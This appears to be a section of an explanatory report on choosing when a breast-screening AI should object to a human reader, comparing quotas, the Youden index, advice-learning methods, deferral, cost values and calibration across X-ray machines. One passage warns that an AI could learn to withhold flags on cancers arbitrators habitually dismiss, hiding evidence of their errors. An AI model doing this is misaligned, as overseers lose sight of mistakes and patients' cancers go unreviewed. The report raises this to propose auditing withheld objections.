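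Another method is to set a limit based on staff capacity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the trial run of Google's system in London, where the researchers had no follow-up results to guide them. They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the human rate. The AI first flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. After the adjustment it flagged 6.7% and 10%, while first readers flagged 4.7% at both, so the second service still missed the recall target by 3.3 percentage points.

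A quota makes sense when arbitrators have no time to spare, because each extra case then delays another, which in effect raises C. In the table, with a = 0.8, a quota of 140 cases would be right if C were between about 2.2 and 5.4 units. If C were only one unit, the programme would lose 244 units by leaving out the next group. A quota of 740 would be worse, because arbitrators would spend time on 400 women whose cases weren't worth reviewing.

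A quota can also hide a fault. If software keeps adjusting the threshold so that the AI always flags 5% of women, a new X-ray machine that distorts the scores will change which women the AI flags but not how many, so the fault may go unnoticed.

A third method is to choose the threshold at which the AI is most accurate on its own. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22,673 Swiss mammograms by maximizing the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This method requires no information about readers or arbitrators and makes products easy to compare. At that threshold, however, the AI flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, whereas the two radiologists had sent only 6.3% to a consensus conference.

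The index flags so many because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the Swiss data, one point of sensitivity equaled 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity equaled 225 healthy women, so the index treats one missed cancer as equal to 173 false alarms. That might be reasonable if a false alarm only meant a quick look by an arbitrator, but not if many false alarms led to recalls. The index also doesn't account for what the human reader has already found.

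### Objecting only where it adds value

In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) train the AI to account for the downsides of disagreement. A person decides first, the AI may then offer advice, and the person makes the final decision. The loss is the harm from wrong final decisions plus a fixed penalty for each time the AI contradicts the person. The AI offers advice only if doing so would lower the expected loss, given how likely the person is to accept it.

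For a single case, this is the same as the objection rule with *a* = *r*. The model assumes that acceptance depends on how confident the person and the AI are, not directly on which of them is right.

The researchers tested their method on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs, with simulated people making the decisions. They compared it with an AI trained only to be accurate, which gave advice on every case. In one heart disease test, the simulated person was right 83% of the time and the comparison AI 78%. The comparison AI made the results worse even when there was no penalty for contradicting the person, while the researchers' method improved the results or at least didn't make them worse.

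In another test, a simulated doctor diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was almost certain of every diagnosis. Most of the patients were men, yet 65% of the new method's objections were about women. The doctor was also nearly twice as likely to accept them, because the AI had learned to object when it was both accurate and confident.

In a third test, missing the disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The new method increased wrong decisions by 17.6%, but did more good than the accurate AI because it prevented more of the serious mistakes. An AI that makes good objections can therefore lead a team to make more errors overall.

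This is the most complete alternative, but the evidence for it comes only from simulations. The method also needs a record of each person's decisions, confidence and response to advice. A programme where several people take turns as arbitrators might not have enough cases for each of them.

A more serious problem is that the AI could learn not to flag the cancers that arbitrators habitually dismiss. This saves time in the short run, because an objection that nobody will uphold does no good, but it also removes the evidence that the arbitrators are making a mistake. A programme that uses this method should record the objections the AI withholds and send a random sample of them to arbitration.

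### Handing cases over

In "learning to defer", an AI learns to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. Wolczynski and colleagues note that most earlier research on training AI to make decisions with people has taken this form. The AI should keep a case if the harm from its mistakes would be less than the harm from the person's mistakes plus the value of the person's time.

If the AI clears 1,000 women with low AI scores and one of them has cancer, the programme misses that cancer, a loss of 200 units. If a human reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% made the final decision instead, the loss would be about 1,040 units, mostly from 40 false recalls. This assumes that each human reading adds 0.2 units of loss, a fifth as much as an arbitration. If 30 of the women had cancer, the loss would be 6,000 units from clearing them all and about 2,200 from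 human reading, so the AI should hand the cases over to the human reader.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simpler version, in which the AI's training does not depend on how well the radiologist performs. The AI decides the cases it is confident are normal or suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers simulated this on mammograms from eight German sites and assumed radiologists would accept every confident AI decision.

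This can save a lot of reading, but it only determines who should decide a case, not when a checker should disagree with someone. If the AI confidently clears a woman who has cancer, no person checks its decision. The programme also can't measure how well people would have done on the cases the AI decides unless it sends people a random sample of those cases.

A more modest use of the idea would be to have a second person read the mammogram when the AI's score is in the range where its opinion should not change the human reader's decision. That would cost less than an arbitration, and the case would still get a second opinion.

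### When people disagree about benefits and harms

One objection to the rule is that nobody knows the right values for B and K. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which uses a similar calculation to choose between positions for breast radiotherapy, acknowledges that in most applications it is impossible to measure the benefit of a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one.

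Real prices can at least show whether the units are plausible. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts the staff cost of reading a British mammogram at about £25. If a quick arbitration costs the same, a false recall worth 20 units costs about £500. An ultrasound and a biopsy together cost £441 to £468, which leaves little of the £500 to cover the distress of a woman who has both, though many recalled women don't need a biopsy.

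On the same scale, detecting a cancer is worth £5,000. Britain usually values a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, at £20,000 when judging value for money, so this benefit equals a quarter of a QALY. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, screening detected 219 more cancers per 100,000 women when AI replaced one reader, and added about 19 QALYs. That is less than a tenth of a QALY per extra cancer detected, or about 70 units. The estimate is rough because the total also reflects changes in false alarms and leaves out savings on treatment. But if B is 70, the threshold for objecting rises from 1.2% to 3.5% with good arbitrators, and from 3.3% to 9.1% with poor ones.

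Overdiagnosis also raises the threshold. Suppose that 20% of the cancers found would never have caused harm, and that treating one of these does 100 units of damage. The average benefit of finding a cancer then falls from 200 units to 140, and the threshold with good arbitrators rises to 1.8%.

Following a cost calculation literally can mean having no disagreement at all, because no human reader is left. In Hill and Roadevin's model, replacing both readers with AI was the best value, saving £160 per woman. Adding AI to two human readers produced the largest health gain but cost £317,423 per QALY. However, the estimated health gain from AI alone was so uncertain that it could have been a loss.

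In other models, the best plan depends heavily on how we weigh money against health. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that AI alone gave the greatest health gains but caused many more false alarms. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the plan that saved the most money on reading cut the QALYs gained from 10.8 to 5.2.

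People who disagree about the values may still agree about the threshold, because the software offers only six operating points and small differences in values often won't change which one is best. In live use, the looser Hungarian setting would be better only if detecting a cancer were worth about 1,190 arbitrations. In the larger pilot, where the looser setting found two more cancers and caused six more false recalls, detecting a cancer would have to be worth 435. The first figure is based on one cancer and the second on two, but they suggest that anyone who values detecting a cancer at less than about 400 arbitrations should choose the stricter setting.

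The choice is also easier if the results change abruptly around one threshold. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* examined 40,829 Dutch screening mammograms that radiologists had scored by how suspicious they looked. Compared with the threshold that gave a recall rate of 2.33%, a stricter one would have found substantially fewer cancers, and a looser one would have gained relatively little.

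A programme should therefore calculate the threshold for a range of values before arguing about which values are right. If every reasonable value gives the same setting, there is no need to argue. If not, the programme should publish the values it chose so that patients and staff can challenge them. A quota or a matched rate also implies a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found, but a programme can adopt either without defending that judgement.

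### When the chance of cancer is wrong

The rule also needs an accurate p, which AI scores don't always provide. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system was not perfectly calibrated, meaning its scores didn't translate exactly into chances of disease.

A score calibrated perfectly on all screened women can still overstate the chance of cancer in women the reader has cleared. In the earlier example, a score was ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Among all screened women, 0.8% of whom have cancer, that score means a 7.5% chance of cancer. Among women the reader has cleared, it means at most about a 1.6% chance, and less if the AI and the reader tend to make the same mistakes. A programme that used the 7.5% figure for cleared women would disagree with readers far too often.

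The best remedy is to take the women whom readers have cleared, group them by AI score, and count how many in each group turn out to have cancer. This takes a lot of data. In the invented table, the group with a 2% chance has 200 women and four cancers. With so few cancers, the true chance could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, a range that includes both thresholds in the worked example. Narrowing it to between 1.5% and 2.5% would take about 3,000 women in that group, or about 150,000 screened. A centre that screens 20,000 women a year would need almost eight years, so programmes should pool their results.

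The relationship between score and risk also varies between machines. In the Swiss study, the best thresholds on a scale of 0 to 100 were 37 for Siemens machines, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. A common threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without missing any more cancers.

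Using a threshold set for a different manufacturer's machine can greatly change an AI's false-positive rate and the number of cancers it finds. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish images. Applying thresholds set on GE images to Philips images raised the false-positive rate by 63% to 442%. Applying thresholds set on Philips images to GE images lowered it by 39% to 78%, but the systems also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

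A standard correction for each manufacturer wouldn't solve this. The GE threshold was too loose for Philips images in the Swedish study, but would have been too strict for them in the Swiss one. The two studies used different AI systems, and perhaps different models of machine. In the British data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer of two Hologic models and 6.3% of those imaged on the older.

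These are good reasons to recheck the scores at every site, but they don't count against the rule. The benefit of finding a cancer doesn't depend on the X-ray machine, so a programme can keep the same threshold for p and change only how it converts scores into probabilities. If a machine's images make the AI less accurate, though, changing the conversion won't fix that. Blum and colleagues found that even with a threshold set for Philips images, the AI flagged only 27 of the 35 cancers on them, and they suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for it.

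### Other mistakes, and no arbitrator

The same formula gives very different thresholds for other kinds of mistake. The values in the table are again invented.

| Situation | Change from the breast screening example with a = 0.8 | Object if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | None | 1.2% |
| Rare fatal miss | B = 10,000 | 0.025% |
| Common minor error | B = 3, K = 1 | 43% |
| No arbitrator, every flag leads to recall | C = 0, a = 1, r = 1 | 9.1% |

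For a rare but fatal miss, such as a torn aorta (the body's main artery) on a scan ordered for back pain, it is worth objecting even if the chance of a miss is only one in 4,000. But at that threshold nearly every objection is a false alarm, and doctors may start dismissing them all, which would lower a. If a fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the threshold would rise to one in 500. The designer therefore has to estimate a for the number of objections that doctors would actually receive, not from a short test with a few clear cases.

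Some common errors are minor, such as a slip in a report that doesn't affect treatment. The AI should object to such a slip only if it is fairly sure. If correcting the slip is worth less than 1.25 units, the AI shouldn't object even when it is certain. A monthly list of these slips would take less of the radiologist's time than an interruption for each one.

When there is no arbitrator and every flag leads to a recall, the threshold is K / (B + K), or 9.1%. In the invented table, the AI would flag only the 40 women with very high scores. It would find all four cancers among them and cause 36 false recalls, for a net value of 80. The better arbitrators raised the net value to 1,252, and even those who dismissed 70% of correct flags raised it to 208.

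But if arbitrators upheld 30% of correct flags and 25% of false ones, the threshold would be 9.2%, almost the same as with no arbitrator. The same applies if the first reader reconsiders her own decision. If she accepts half of the AI's correct objections and half of its wrong ones, the threshold is 10%, and the AI should object only when the evidence is strong enough to justify a recall without her.
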